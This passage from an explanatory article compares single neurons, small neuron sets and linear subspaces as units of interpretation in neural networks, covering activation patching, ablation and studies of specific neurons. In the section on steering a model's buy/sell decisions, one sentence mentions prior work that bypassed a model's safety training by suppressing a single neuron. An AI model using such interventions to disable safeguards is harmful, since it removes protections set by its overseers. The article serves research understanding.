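# Single neurons, small neuron sets or linear subspaces: which unit explains what a neural network computes

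## What neurons, directions and subspaces are, and how patching tests them

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing long lists of numbers through a series of layers. Programmers don't write the rules it follows; training produces them by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good. Anyone can inspect the resulting arithmetic, but it is hard to understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find which internal quantities represent recognisable things, such as the city a landmark is in or whether to carry the one in an addition, and how later layers use those quantities.

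A researcher who sets out to do this has to decide whether to look within a layer at single neurons, small sets of neurons, or linear subspaces, which involve many neurons at once. The choice matters because a catalogue of labelled neurons describes the network fairly if the landmark's city is kept in one neuron, but misleads if the city is a pattern over thousands of neurons that also carry other things.

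### Neurons, directions and subspaces

For any given input, a layer holds a vector, which is a list of numbers called activations, with one entry for each neuron. For example, a layer of three neurons might hold (2, 1, 4) for one input and (9, 2, 0) for another, so the first neuron's activation changes from 2 to 9. Each vector can also be pictured as a point in three-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, but the arithmetic is the same.

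A direction is a vector of length 1 in that space, such as u = (0.6, 0.8, 0). We read the layer along u by multiplying each neuron's value by the matching entry of u and adding the results. The first input gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the second gives 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7. This reading depends on both of the first two neurons, so different layer values can produce the same result. A layer at (5, 5, 0), for example, would also give 7. A single neuron is also a direction, since reading the layer along (1, 0, 0) returns the first neuron's value.

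A subspace is the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding chosen directions. The multiples of u form a line, which is a one-dimensional subspace, and u and (0, 0, 1) together span a plane.

### Where a transformer keeps its neurons

Today's language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), give each token a vector, and refine the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which lets one position draw on earlier positions, and a feed-forward part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running sum called the residual stream. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory that each attention head, a unit of the attention part, reads from and writes to through its own low-dimensional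 subspace.

The MLP works in three steps. It multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a new, usually longer, list of numbers. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number separately; the simplest such function turns negative numbers into zero. Finally, it multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection, to get a vector that fits the residual stream again. We can therefore look for a "neuron" in at least three places: the MLP activations, which are the values just after the nonlinearity; the MLP outputs, which the down-projection produces; and the residual stream, which is the sum to which those outputs are added. Only the MLP activations have had a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate separately.

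Authors disagree about what counts as a neuron. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), applies the word to a single dimension of any hidden vector, whether or not a nonlinearity comes before it. Others reserve it for units that follow a nonlinearity. The wider usage is harmless if the location is stated, but otherwise readers can easily mistake what was tested. When *MIB* tests which part of a vector carries a concept, it uses vectors from the residual stream and attention heads, so its scores for "neurons" do not measure MLP activations.

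### Localised and distributed encoding

The disagreement is much older than the transformer. In 1986 David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their research group published *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes on networks of simple units as models of the mind. Its third chapter, *Distributed Representations*, by Geoffrey Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, compares two schemes. A local representation uses one unit for each entity. A distributed representation uses a pattern of activity over many units for each entity, and each unit helps represent many entities.

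Hinton and colleagues preferred the second scheme partly because of how it learns. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions by changing the connections from the units that are active for "chimpanzee". If "gorilla" is a similar pattern over the same units, the change also applies to gorillas, and later evidence about other apes can strengthen or undo it. In a local scheme, changing the chimpanzee unit's connections does not affect the gorilla unit. To separate what is true of all apes from what is peculiar to chimpanzees, Hinton and colleagues divided the units into two groups, one with the same pattern for every ape and one whose pattern differs between apes. That network represents "is an ape" in a specific set of units, larger than one neuron but smaller than the whole layer.

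Paul Smolensky's chapter in the second volume, on the neural and conceptual interpretation of such models, discusses how units relate to concepts. Millière and Buckner cite it, along with the work of Rumelhart's group, for the observation that single neurons and small clusters often encode information about several concepts. This view displaced the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical neuron that fires only at the thought of one's grandmother. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports the philosopher Tim van Gelder's point that connectionists use "distributed" in different ways, and that one common sense is only that many units represent each item. Ten neurons that represent one concept and nothing else would be distributed in that sense but not in Hinton's, since he and his co-authors also required that concepts share units.

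A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions, which causes some interference between the features.

### Why a correlation is not enough

One way to find out what a neuron or a direction stands for is to look for something that varies with it. Researchers often train a probe, a small separate classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural, from a layer's activations. A good probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner illustrate this with block letters thrown into a pond. Someone with the right apparatus might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond makes no use of it.

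*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a network that holds a value it doesn't use. The network is small enough to check by inspection. It takes three numbers and outputs their sum. Of its three hidden units, the first holds the sum of the first two inputs, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third holds the third input. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. Because the first unit's output weight is 0, changing its value leaves the output at 6. A probe can still recover the sum of the first two inputs perfectly from that unit, which could wrongly suggest that the network adds the first two numbers and then adds the third.

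The test is to put another number there. Geiger and colleagues take that number from the network's run on a second input and call this an interchange intervention. Suppose the second input is (4, 5, 6), whose first two numbers add up to 9. If a network computed that partial sum in one place and then added the third number, putting the 9 there during the run on (1, 2, 3) should give 9 + 3 = 12. The first unit in the small network above fails this test because the output stays at 6.

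### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is the more common name for the same operation on language models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with a pair of prompts. The source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which a model should complete with "Paris", and the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". (They call the two prompts clean and corrupted.) The experiment takes three runs:

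1. Run the model on the Eiffel Tower prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Colosseum prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation with the one saved in the first run. Everything downstream then proceeds as usual.

If "Paris" becomes more likely in the third run than in the second, the activation at that place matters for the answer. Repeating the third run for every layer, position or component maps where the network represents the difference between the two prompts.

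Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) demonstrate patching on an open-weight model with *PatchLens*, a browser tool that lets non-experts run such experiments. They take the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from the other run and insert it at the same layer while the model processes the base prompt, "The Colosseum is in the city of". The prediction changes from "Rome" to "Paris". When they translate the same state directly into vocabulary, "France" ranks first and "Paris" third. Translating an activation into words is a separate measurement from testing its effect on the output, and here the two give different results.

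How large is an effect? One can compare the probability of "Paris" between runs. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, where a logit is the raw score a model gives a token before it turns scores into probabilities. Write LD for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". The normalised effect is

(LD in the patched run − LD in the base run) / (LD in the source run − LD in the base run),

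which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it restores the Eiffel Tower answer in full. If LD is 4 in the source run, −3 in the base run and 0.5 in the patched run, the effect is 3.5/7, or one half. Their main argument for this measure is that probabilities can miss components that push against the right answer.

The choice of base also affects the results. Some researchers add random noise to the subject's vectors instead of using a prompt about a second landmark. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods by patching MLPs at the last token of the subject in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but much more weakly with a real alternative prompt. Across several versions of the test, the noise peaks were two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that ordinary text does not produce, and they recommend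 real prompts.

A patch can also run in either direction. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes it as a test of what is sufficient to restore a behaviour. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run and tests what is necessary to keep the behaviour. The two tests can disagree. Suppose a model answers "Paris" whenever either of two neurons is high. Denoising one neuron restores the answer, but noising one changes nothing because the other is still high. If the model instead needs both neurons high, denoising one doesn't restore the answer, but noising one removes it. Anyone who claims that a neuron "carries" the answer should therefore say which test they used.

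### Ablation

Ablation is a simpler and older intervention than patching. Researchers set a neuron, or any other part of the activations, to zero or to its average over many inputs, then measure how the network's performance changes. Ablation uses no second prompt, so there is no particular new answer to expect. A drop in performance shows that something depended on the ablated part, but not what.

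Ablation is even harder to interpret when directions share neurons. In the three-neuron layer at (2, 1, 4), setting the first neuron to zero lowers the reading along u from 2 to 0.8. This damages whatever u carries without removing it, and disturbs every other direction that uses the first neuron. Ablating u itself means subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 4). This brings the reading along u to exactly 0 and changes the first two neurons.

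Researchers often run the test the other way round: they keep a chosen set of parts, a circuit, and ablate everything else. The share of the behaviour that survives is the circuit's faithfulness. Mueller and colleagues compute it as

(m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole network) − m(nothing)),

with m a logit difference and "nothing" the network with every part ablated. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone matches the whole network on this measure. The companion test, completeness, ablates the circuit and leaves the rest; if the behaviour survives that, the circuit has missed something.

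### Interchange intervention accuracy

In the landmark example, the patch moves the whole answer from one run to the other. A stricter test starts from an algorithm with an intermediate step and checks whether some part of the network plays the role of that step. Mueller and colleagues use addition with carrying, with 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source. The units digits produce a carry of 1 in the base (7 + 5) but none in the source (0 + 7). If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 with the carry set to 0, it returns 32. So if a certain neuron or subspace holds the carry, patching it from the source run should make the network answer 32 as well. The two prompts' own answers are 42 and 77, so patching the wrong part of the network is unlikely to produce 32.

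Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such patches, over many pairs of inputs, after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. An IIA of 1 means the algorithm correctly predicted the output after every patch.

An IIA score can be misleadingly high, however. When base and source have the same carry, the algorithm predicts no change, so a neuron that does nothing passes. If half the pairs are like that, the neuron scores 50 per cent. Mueller and colleagues therefore choose pairs for which setting the variable changes the output, and they drop the pairs on which the model gets the original sums wrong. An IIA score means little unless we know what an inert part of the network would have scored on the same pairs.

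### Neuron patches are subspace patches

The Eiffel Tower patch replaced the entire vector at one position, so it cannot tell the three views apart: the vector contains every neuron and every subspace. To tell them apart one has to replace less than the whole, and a single rule covers all the ways of doing that. Take the difference between the source vector and the base vector, keep only the part of it that lies in the chosen subspace, and add that part to the base:

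patched vector = base + P(source − base),

where P is the projection onto the subspace. For the line along u, P takes the reading along u and multiplies u by it.

If the base is (2, 1, 4) and the source is (9, 2, 0), the readings along u are 2 and 7. The patch therefore adds 5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0) to the base, and the layer becomes (5, 5, 4). The first two neurons now have values that occurred in neither run, but the reading along u is 7, as in the source, and the component at right angles to u is unchanged from the base. If the chosen direction is a neuron's own axis, the patch copies that neuron's value from the source.

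| What the patch takes from the source | The subspace | Layer after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | the line along (1, 0, 0) | (9, 1, 4) |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | the plane of the first and third axes | (9, 1, 0) |
| Direction u | the line along (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (5, 5, 4) |
| Direction u and neuron 3 | the plane of u and the third axis | (5, 5, 0) |
| The whole layer | all three dimensions | (9, 2, 0) |

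Patching one neuron means patching a one-dimensional subspace that lies along an axis, and patching k neurons means patching the k-dimensional subspace spanned by their axes. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the relation in the same way. Its general method rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates, which can be learned from examples, then swaps the values of some of those coordinates and converts back. Neuron patching is the case that keeps the original coordinates.

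They also point out that neuron patches, like the other kinds, risk putting the network in a state it never produces on its own. One reason Mueller and colleagues give for patching from real inputs is that each part then takes only values the network really produces, but the combination can still be new. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r around the origin, in the plane of two neurons. Taking the first neuron's value from a state at (r, 0) and the second's from a state at (0, r) gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that with enough patches this happens for natural states of any shape except a box whose sides run parallel to the neuron axes. They measured similar departures for learned subspaces. Some departures are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers, and some may set off computations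 that the network never uses on ordinary inputs.

Any k neurons span a k-dimensional subspace, so on the pairs used for the search, the best k-dimensional subspace can never score below the best k neurons. There are also far more subspaces to choose from. A layer of 4,000 neurons offers 4,000 single-neuron patches but infinitely many directions. An actual search may miss the best subspace, but we should expect a modest win for subspaces even if neurons are the right unit. Whether the neuron axes are special is still an open question. It depends on whether patching only along those axes loses little, on new inputs as well as old, and on whether nonlinearities that act on one MLP coordinate at a time lead the network to use them.

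## The case for single neurons

Neurons exist as soon as training ends, whereas learned directions have to be fitted to data, and the fit is never exact. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one reason for going back to neurons. The usual alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns without labels to approximate a layer's activations using a few active features from a large set. What the SAE misses goes into an error term that nobody can interpret, but later layers of the original network still receive it. An SAE may also split one concept into several features, and using SAEs to follow a model through its training takes extra computation. MLP activations avoid these problems. They are the exact values that the down-projection multiplies, so there is no error term.

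A model also has a finite number of neurons, so a researcher can rank them all and test the best. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 MLP neurons each, about 459,000 in all. With that many candidates, a neuron may rank first by luck, so it still needs a test on new inputs, but unlike a direction, it has no entries to tune.

In its strongest form, the view is that some causal variables sit in single neurons, that interventions can find them, and that researchers should try neurons before fitting anything more elaborate, without claiming that every concept has its own neuron. Arora and colleagues consider trying neurons first prudent because nobody yet knows what properties the right features have. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) reports a bolder version from the interpretability company Goodfire, which argued in a 2026 essay that many individual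 MLP neurons are already interpretable.

### Selective, necessary and sufficient

"This neuron represents sentiment" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own test. A neuron is selective for a concept if it is active on inputs that contain the concept and inactive on the rest, which we can check just by recording activations. It is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient to change a behaviour if altering only its value in the layer changes the output as expected.

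A neuron can have one of these properties without the others. The first unit of the adding network described earlier is selective for a partial sum but has no effect on the output. When either of two neurons can make a model answer "Paris", each is sufficient but not necessary.

Yavuz found neurons that a model depends on but that show no sign of selectivity. He tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on ten two-option questions about capital cities, and chose twelve MLP neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all twelve cut the logit difference between the right and the wrong option by 27 per cent, while zeroing twelve random neurons from the same layers made almost no difference. One neuron, number 692 in layer 14, had the largest effect on all ten questions. When Yavuz replaced the twelve neurons' values with values from other capital questions, the logit difference hardly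 changed. The neurons took nearly the same values every time, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. The model relies to some degree on this almost constant signal, but there is no evidence that the signal is related to which city is right.

### The sentiment neuron

The sentiment neuron is older than today's large transformers. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found it in a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a running state at each step. A neuron here is one coordinate of that state. The network had one layer of 4,096 units and trained for about a month to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, with no labels for which reviews were favourable.

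To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran it over reviews and trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative reviews using the network's final state for each. On IMDB film reviews, the values of one unit formed two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier using all 4,096 units. They concluded that the unit held almost all the sentiment information that the model kept.

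Radford and colleagues also fixed the unit at +1 or −1 at every step while the network wrote new reviews. With +1 it produced lines such as "Best hammock ever!", and with −1 lines such as "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since one of the negative samples opens with "Great little item." They suggested that the training data might be the cause, because it had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. The printed samples show a clear effect, but its size is unknown because the researchers did not count how often the tone came out as intended.

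This is good evidence that the neuron was selective and fair evidence that it was sufficient to change the tone, but it doesn't test whether the neuron was necessary. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, used the published weights to retrain the sentiment classifier under three conditions on four collections of reviews. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

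| What the classifier receives | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All units except the sentiment neuron | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| The sentiment neuron only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, and on the Stanford set accuracy rose slightly. Using the neuron alone reduced it by about 3 points on the three collections of short texts but only 0.82 on IMDB, whose reviews are much longer. Radford and colleagues had based their conclusion on IMDB, the most favourable of the four datasets. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers, each on 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the one using the sentiment neuron alone.

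So the final state carried sentiment not only in one neuron but also, redundantly, across many others. This is compatible with the 92.30 per cent, because a state can hold the same information twice.

The ablation also has a limit. Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron from a classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier on the inputs that remained. They did not delete it from the network while the network was generating text. A text generator that loses a neuron gets no such retraining, and it may have relied on that neuron even though other units held similar information. Neither study tested whether the network needed the sentiment neuron to write a hostile review.

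Donnelly and Roegiest also reproduced the network and again found one strongly predictive neuron, but with the opposite sign. The original neuron is therefore unlikely to have been an accident of a single training run.

### One neuron and fifty state capitals

Arora and colleagues provide a more exact test in a modern transformer, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They asked it two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the steps are Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. For the Dallas question, they used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model's leading answers, and kept the 257 highest-scoring neurons. Using automatically written descriptions, they sorted 23 of these by hand into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". The top-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group, L23/N8079 (neuron 8,079 in layer 23),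 had the description "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals".

They then changed only this neuron on 50 questions of the same kind, multiplying its activation by factors from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25. A factor of 0 ablates the neuron, 1 leaves the model unchanged, and 2 doubles the activation. At each setting they recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question. For most questions, changing this neuron was enough to flip the top answer from the capital to the state, the equivalent of answering "Texas" instead of "Austin".

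With the neuron damaged, the model gave the result of the first step, as though it had skipped the second. We should expect this error if the neuron helps to turn a state into its capital. If it merely helped the model to answer fluently, damaging it should produce assorted mistakes. The finding also held well beyond the one question that had led Arora and colleagues to the neuron.

The neuron cannot compute the capital by itself, because it has only one activation at each position, which is not enough to specify which of fifty cities to name. It is sufficient to change the answer in most cases, but the identity of the state must come from elsewhere in the network. The circuits that Arora and colleagues traced for other tasks contain a hundred neurons or more. The experiment also does not establish that the neuron is selective, since it covers only questions about state capitals. The same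 neuron might be active, and affect the output, in quite different text.

### Other single-neuron interventions

Yavuz's second experiment helps show how common such neurons are, because it counts failures as well as successes. It used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where the answer is Scar and the intermediate step is Simba. Yavuz patched MLP neurons at the last token with their values from the first-step question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and counted a flip when the logit of "Simba" overtook that of "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected twelve neurons, including the six with the largest measured effects out of 300 candidates, and tried every subset of the twelve.

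Of the 28 questions that all twelve neurons together could flip, a single neuron was enough for 8: 1 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 4 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 3 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. The models are small and the questions few, and a flip in logits is a weaker result than a changed sentence. Still, single neurons with decisive effects seem to exist but be in the minority, at least for this kind of question.

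Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, went looking for one neuron that could control a model's readiness to buy or sell shares. They gave five models, from 8 billion to 109 billion parameters, equal amounts of good and bad news about each of 427 companies and asked for a decision. The score was

(number of "buy" decisions − number of "sell" decisions) / (total number of decisions),

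which runs from −1 to 1. The intervention added a constant to one MLP activation at every token. In all five models the score moved steadily in one direction as the constant grew, and in four of them it covered nearly the whole range.

To avoid selecting a neuron that did well only by chance, Park and colleagues first screened neurons by gradients, then used half of the companies to work out which constant should produce each target score, and applied those constants to the other half. For Qwen3-8B, the best neuron, L23/F4099, had a root-mean-square error of only 0.038 from its targets. They found no systematic loss of performance on seven general and financial benchmarks at the calibrated settings, so the neuron's effect did not come from damaging the model. They also cite earlier work in which researchers bypassed a model's safety training by suppressing one neuron.

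However, the experiment is weak evidence of what the neuron normally does. Park and colleagues chose it for its power over the decision and did not need to show that it tracks optimism about shares in ordinary text. Adding a constant at every token may also push the neuron to values it never takes without intervention, a danger that Grant and colleagues described for patches in general. Three other neurons in Qwen3-8B could also move the score across the full range, with slightly larger errors, so we can't infer from the success of L23/F4099 that the model keeps its investment stance there.

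Testing neurons one by one is also difficult in practice because there are hundreds of thousands of candidates. Researchers usually rank them by a gradient, which predicts the effect of a very small change, and then measure only the highest-ranked neurons. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) reports measurements on neurons drawn from the 16 with the highest predicted effects. Some of them lowered the logit of the correct token when they were predicted to raise it, and the effects did not grow in proportion to the size of the intervention. Researchers can therefore use a gradient ranking to choose candidates, but they have to carry out the intervention before claiming an effect.

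### When the description is wrong

Neurons are appealing largely because people hope to interpret each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most and describing what those inputs have in common. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to write such descriptions for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested these descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, and their findings are the strongest evidence against accepting such descriptions without checking them.

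They sampled 300 descriptions from the 0.6 per cent that GPT-4's own scoring rated highest. For each, they collected sentences that contained something the description covers and sentences on which the neuron was active. The neuron was active on 64 per cent of the items that fitted its description (the precision), and only 50 per cent of the items that activated it fitted the description (the recall). The F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. A perfect score is 1, and descriptions paired with random neurons scored 0. Fitting a small probe to each neuron's activation raised the score only to 0.60. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in a sentence about a music class, but not on "Thursday" in a sentence about groceries. It was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

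GPT-4 could rate such descriptions so highly because Bills and colleagues had scored each one on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The description is wrong about half of what it covers, but ten excerpts will hardly ever include "2001", so the mistake goes unnoticed.

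Huang and colleagues then tested causal effects with interchange interventions. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", giving it the value it has for the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They built similar tasks for numbers, verbs, times and places, ranked neurons by how well the relevant description was supposed to fit them, and patched the top 1 per cent, 6 per cent and so on up to all of them. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, neurons picked by description did no better than neurons picked at random. Neurons picked by how closely their activations followed the relevant words did far better. In the first layer, the best 20 per cent by that measure accounted for 80 per cent of the effect, but that was still hundreds of neurons. They found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted.

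That seems to contradict the results of 2026, but the tasks differ. In most of Huang and colleagues' tasks, the patched part has to carry one value out of many, such as which year or which country. The later successes mostly involve switching between two outcomes, such as capital or state, or buy or sell. A single number suits a switch far better than a choice among 50 capitals. The later researchers also chose their neurons by estimated effects on the output, not by a description. The models differ too, and Huang and colleagues themselves warned against extending their result directly to architectures other than GPT-2 XL's.

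A second warning comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They studied the 768 numbers in the final layer of BERT, an early transformer, at a special token that stands for the whole sentence. For one of these numbers, neuron 221, they looked up the sentences with the highest activations in several collections of text. The top sentences asked about the meaning of songs in questions from the website Quora, began with dates and described historical events in Wikipedia passages, and showed characters pulling things out of pockets and bags in novels. Anyone who used only one collection would have given the neuron a clear and confident label, but the label would have depended on the collection. On average, Bolukbasi and colleagues counted 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections.

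They trace the effect largely to how BERT arranges sentences. Each collection of sentences occupies its own region of the space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be similar, whether or not the direction means anything. Consistent with this, two annotators agreed that there was a pattern in 80 per cent of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82 per cent of those for random directions, but in only 14 per cent of random sets of sentences.

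This is evidence against inferring meanings from top examples, but it doesn't favour directions over neurons, since both produced the illusion equally. It also doesn't apply directly to MLP activations, because the final-layer state doesn't have a nonlinearity applied to each coordinate. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found some stable meanings. In 1.9 per cent of pairings of a neuron with a common word, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily rarer along the neuron's axis in all four collections, which would almost never happen by chance.

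A defender of neurons can reply that a badly described neuron may still have a causal role. Huang and colleagues' own results support this reply. In the same model and on the same tasks, neurons chosen by their activations had large effects, while neurons chosen by GPT-4's descriptions had almost none, so the descriptions picked out the wrong neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues made no interventions, so their study cannot show that neuron 221 has no causal role. Labels drawn from top examples also describe only the inputs that activate a neuron. They leave out its effect on the outputs, which the argument over L23/N8079 depends on.

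The reply preserves the claim that single neurons have causal roles, but it weakens the claim that they are easy to read. A neuron that reliably changes an answer is useful for control, but it explains little if nobody can state what it means. To explain the neuron, researchers need a description that predicts both when the neuron is active and what changes when they alter it, including on kinds of text they did not use to write the description.

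## The case for small sets of neurons

In Yavuz's second experiment, a single neuron could flip the answer on 8 of 28 questions, while the other 20 needed several neurons at once. Results like this suggest that a causal variable may be encoded in a handful of neurons, or a few hundred, even if none of them determines the output alone.

Small sets keep most of the advantages of single neurons, but they are much harder to find. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, which form about 105 billion pairs and vastly more sets of ten. Nobody can test them all, so researchers usually rank neurons by their individual effects and build sets from the highest-ranked ones. Much of the evidence for small sets therefore depends on how well this shortcut works.

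### From single patches to a curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Patch each neuron alone, over many pairs of inputs, and record the average change in the output.
2. Rank the neurons by that change.
3. Patch the top k neurons together, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.
4. Plot the joint effect against k.

A toy example shows why the third step is necessary. Suppose 100 neurons encode whether the subject of a sentence is plural, each contributing 1 per cent of the signal. Each neuron is 0 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one. The next layer adds them up, and the logit difference between "are" and "is" equals the sum minus 50, so the network writes "are" if the sum is above 50 and "is" otherwise. The base sentence has a singular subject and the source sentence has a plural one.

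| Neurons patched | Sum | Logit difference | Normalised effect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −50 | 0 | is |
| 1 | 1 | −49 | 0.01 | is |
| 25 | 25 | −25 | 0.25 | is |
| 51 | 51 | 1 | 0.51 | are |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 1 | are |

No single patch changes the output, so every neuron has an interchange intervention accuracy of 0. Patching in the opposite direction also fails, because setting one neuron to its singular value in the plural sentence leaves a sum of 99, and the network still outputs "are". Anyone who tested neurons one at a time and checked only the outputs would conclude that none of the 100 matters, although together they determine the verb.

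The shape of the curve also depends on the measure. The effect on the logit difference rises by 0.01 with each neuron, while the effect measured by flipped answers stays at 0 for the first 50 neurons and jumps to 1 at the 51st, even though that neuron is no more important than the others.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Reveals Shared Causal Subspaces in Brain-to-Speech Decoders* (Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta, 2026) interprets three shapes that such a curve can take. A fast rise to a plateau suggests that a compact set of neurons carries the information. A slow rise, like the straight line in the toy case, suggests a more distributed encoding. A rise followed by a fall suggests that the neurons added later interfere with the earlier ones.

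The height of a plateau matters as well as how soon it comes, because a curve that levels off at 0.4 leaves more than half of the effect unexplained. The curve can also fall without interference between neurons, because any neurons that have negative effects on their own come last in the ranking and lower the curve when k reaches them.

### A speech decoder without a decisive neuron

Maghsoudi and colleagues applied the procedure to a small network that reconstructs speech from brain activity, recorded through electrodes implanted in one participant. The participant produced 100 Mandarin sentences twice aloud, twice by silently miming the words, and twice by imagining them. Mimed and imagined speech are harder to decode than speech spoken aloud. The researchers asked whether neuron values from a spoken sentence would help a decoder trained on mimed speech to reconstruct the same sentence,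 then repeated the test for all six pairings of a source and a target condition.

They patched neurons in two places, an early layer of 64 neurons and a later recurrent layer of 512, and measured the change in correlation between the decoder's output and a spectrogram of the correct speech. Patching one neuron changed this correlation by about 0.0001 on average, and no neuron stood out. When they patched the top-ranked neurons together, the correlation for mimed and imagined speech rose at first but lost some of that gain as they added more neurons, so the gains came from small groups. The later layer generally reached its peak with fewer neurons than the early one. Patching in values from speech produced aloud helped most, but no source of values improved the decoding of speech produced aloud.

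Maghsoudi and colleagues also measured how much the top neurons for a given target overlapped between the two source conditions. In the later layer, the overlap (shared neurons divided by all neurons in either group) settled at around 0.3 to 0.4, five to eight times the level expected by chance. In the early layer, it was no higher than chance. The researchers call the shared part a "causal subspace", but each patch copied whole neurons, so this subspace is a set of neurons, and the experiment did not look for directions that combine several neurons.

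The study demonstrates the method unusually cleanly because the sentence stays the same and only the manner of speaking changes, but it provides little evidence about neural networks in general. The researchers acknowledge that it covers one person and one architecture. They kept the test sentences out of the decoder's training, but they don't describe using separate sentences to rank neurons and to test the groups. If they used the same sentences for both, some neurons could have ranked highly by luck and then appeared to help, because individual effects were as small as 0.0001.

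### Why individual effects can give the wrong order

Ranking by individual effects works well if the effects simply add up. A second toy case shows what happens when they don't. Five neurons each hold 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run, and the logit difference rises by

3 × max(A, B) + 2 × C + 6 × D × E.

A and B are duplicates, so either one is enough for the first term. C works alone. D and E have an effect only when both are high. Patching all five raises the logit difference by 11.

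| Neuron | Gain from patching it alone into the base run | Loss from corrupting it alone in the source run |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 6 |
| E | 0 | 6 |

If we rank by the middle column and add neurons in the order A, B, C, D, E, the joint effect is 3, 3, 5, 5 and then 11. D and E are the best pair, with a joint effect of 6, but this ranking puts them last. A researcher who stopped at four neurons would see a plateau and miss more than half of the effect. Ranking by the right-hand column puts D and E first but makes the duplicates A and B look useless.

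A more careful search re-ranks the remaining neurons after each choice. After choosing A, it would skip B, which now adds nothing, and take C. It would still miss D and E, because adding either one alone gains nothing.

Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, give a general account of the problem. They define a component's interaction with the rest of the network as

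Y(clean run) − Y(corrupted run with the component clean) − Y(clean run with the component corrupted) + Y(corrupted run),

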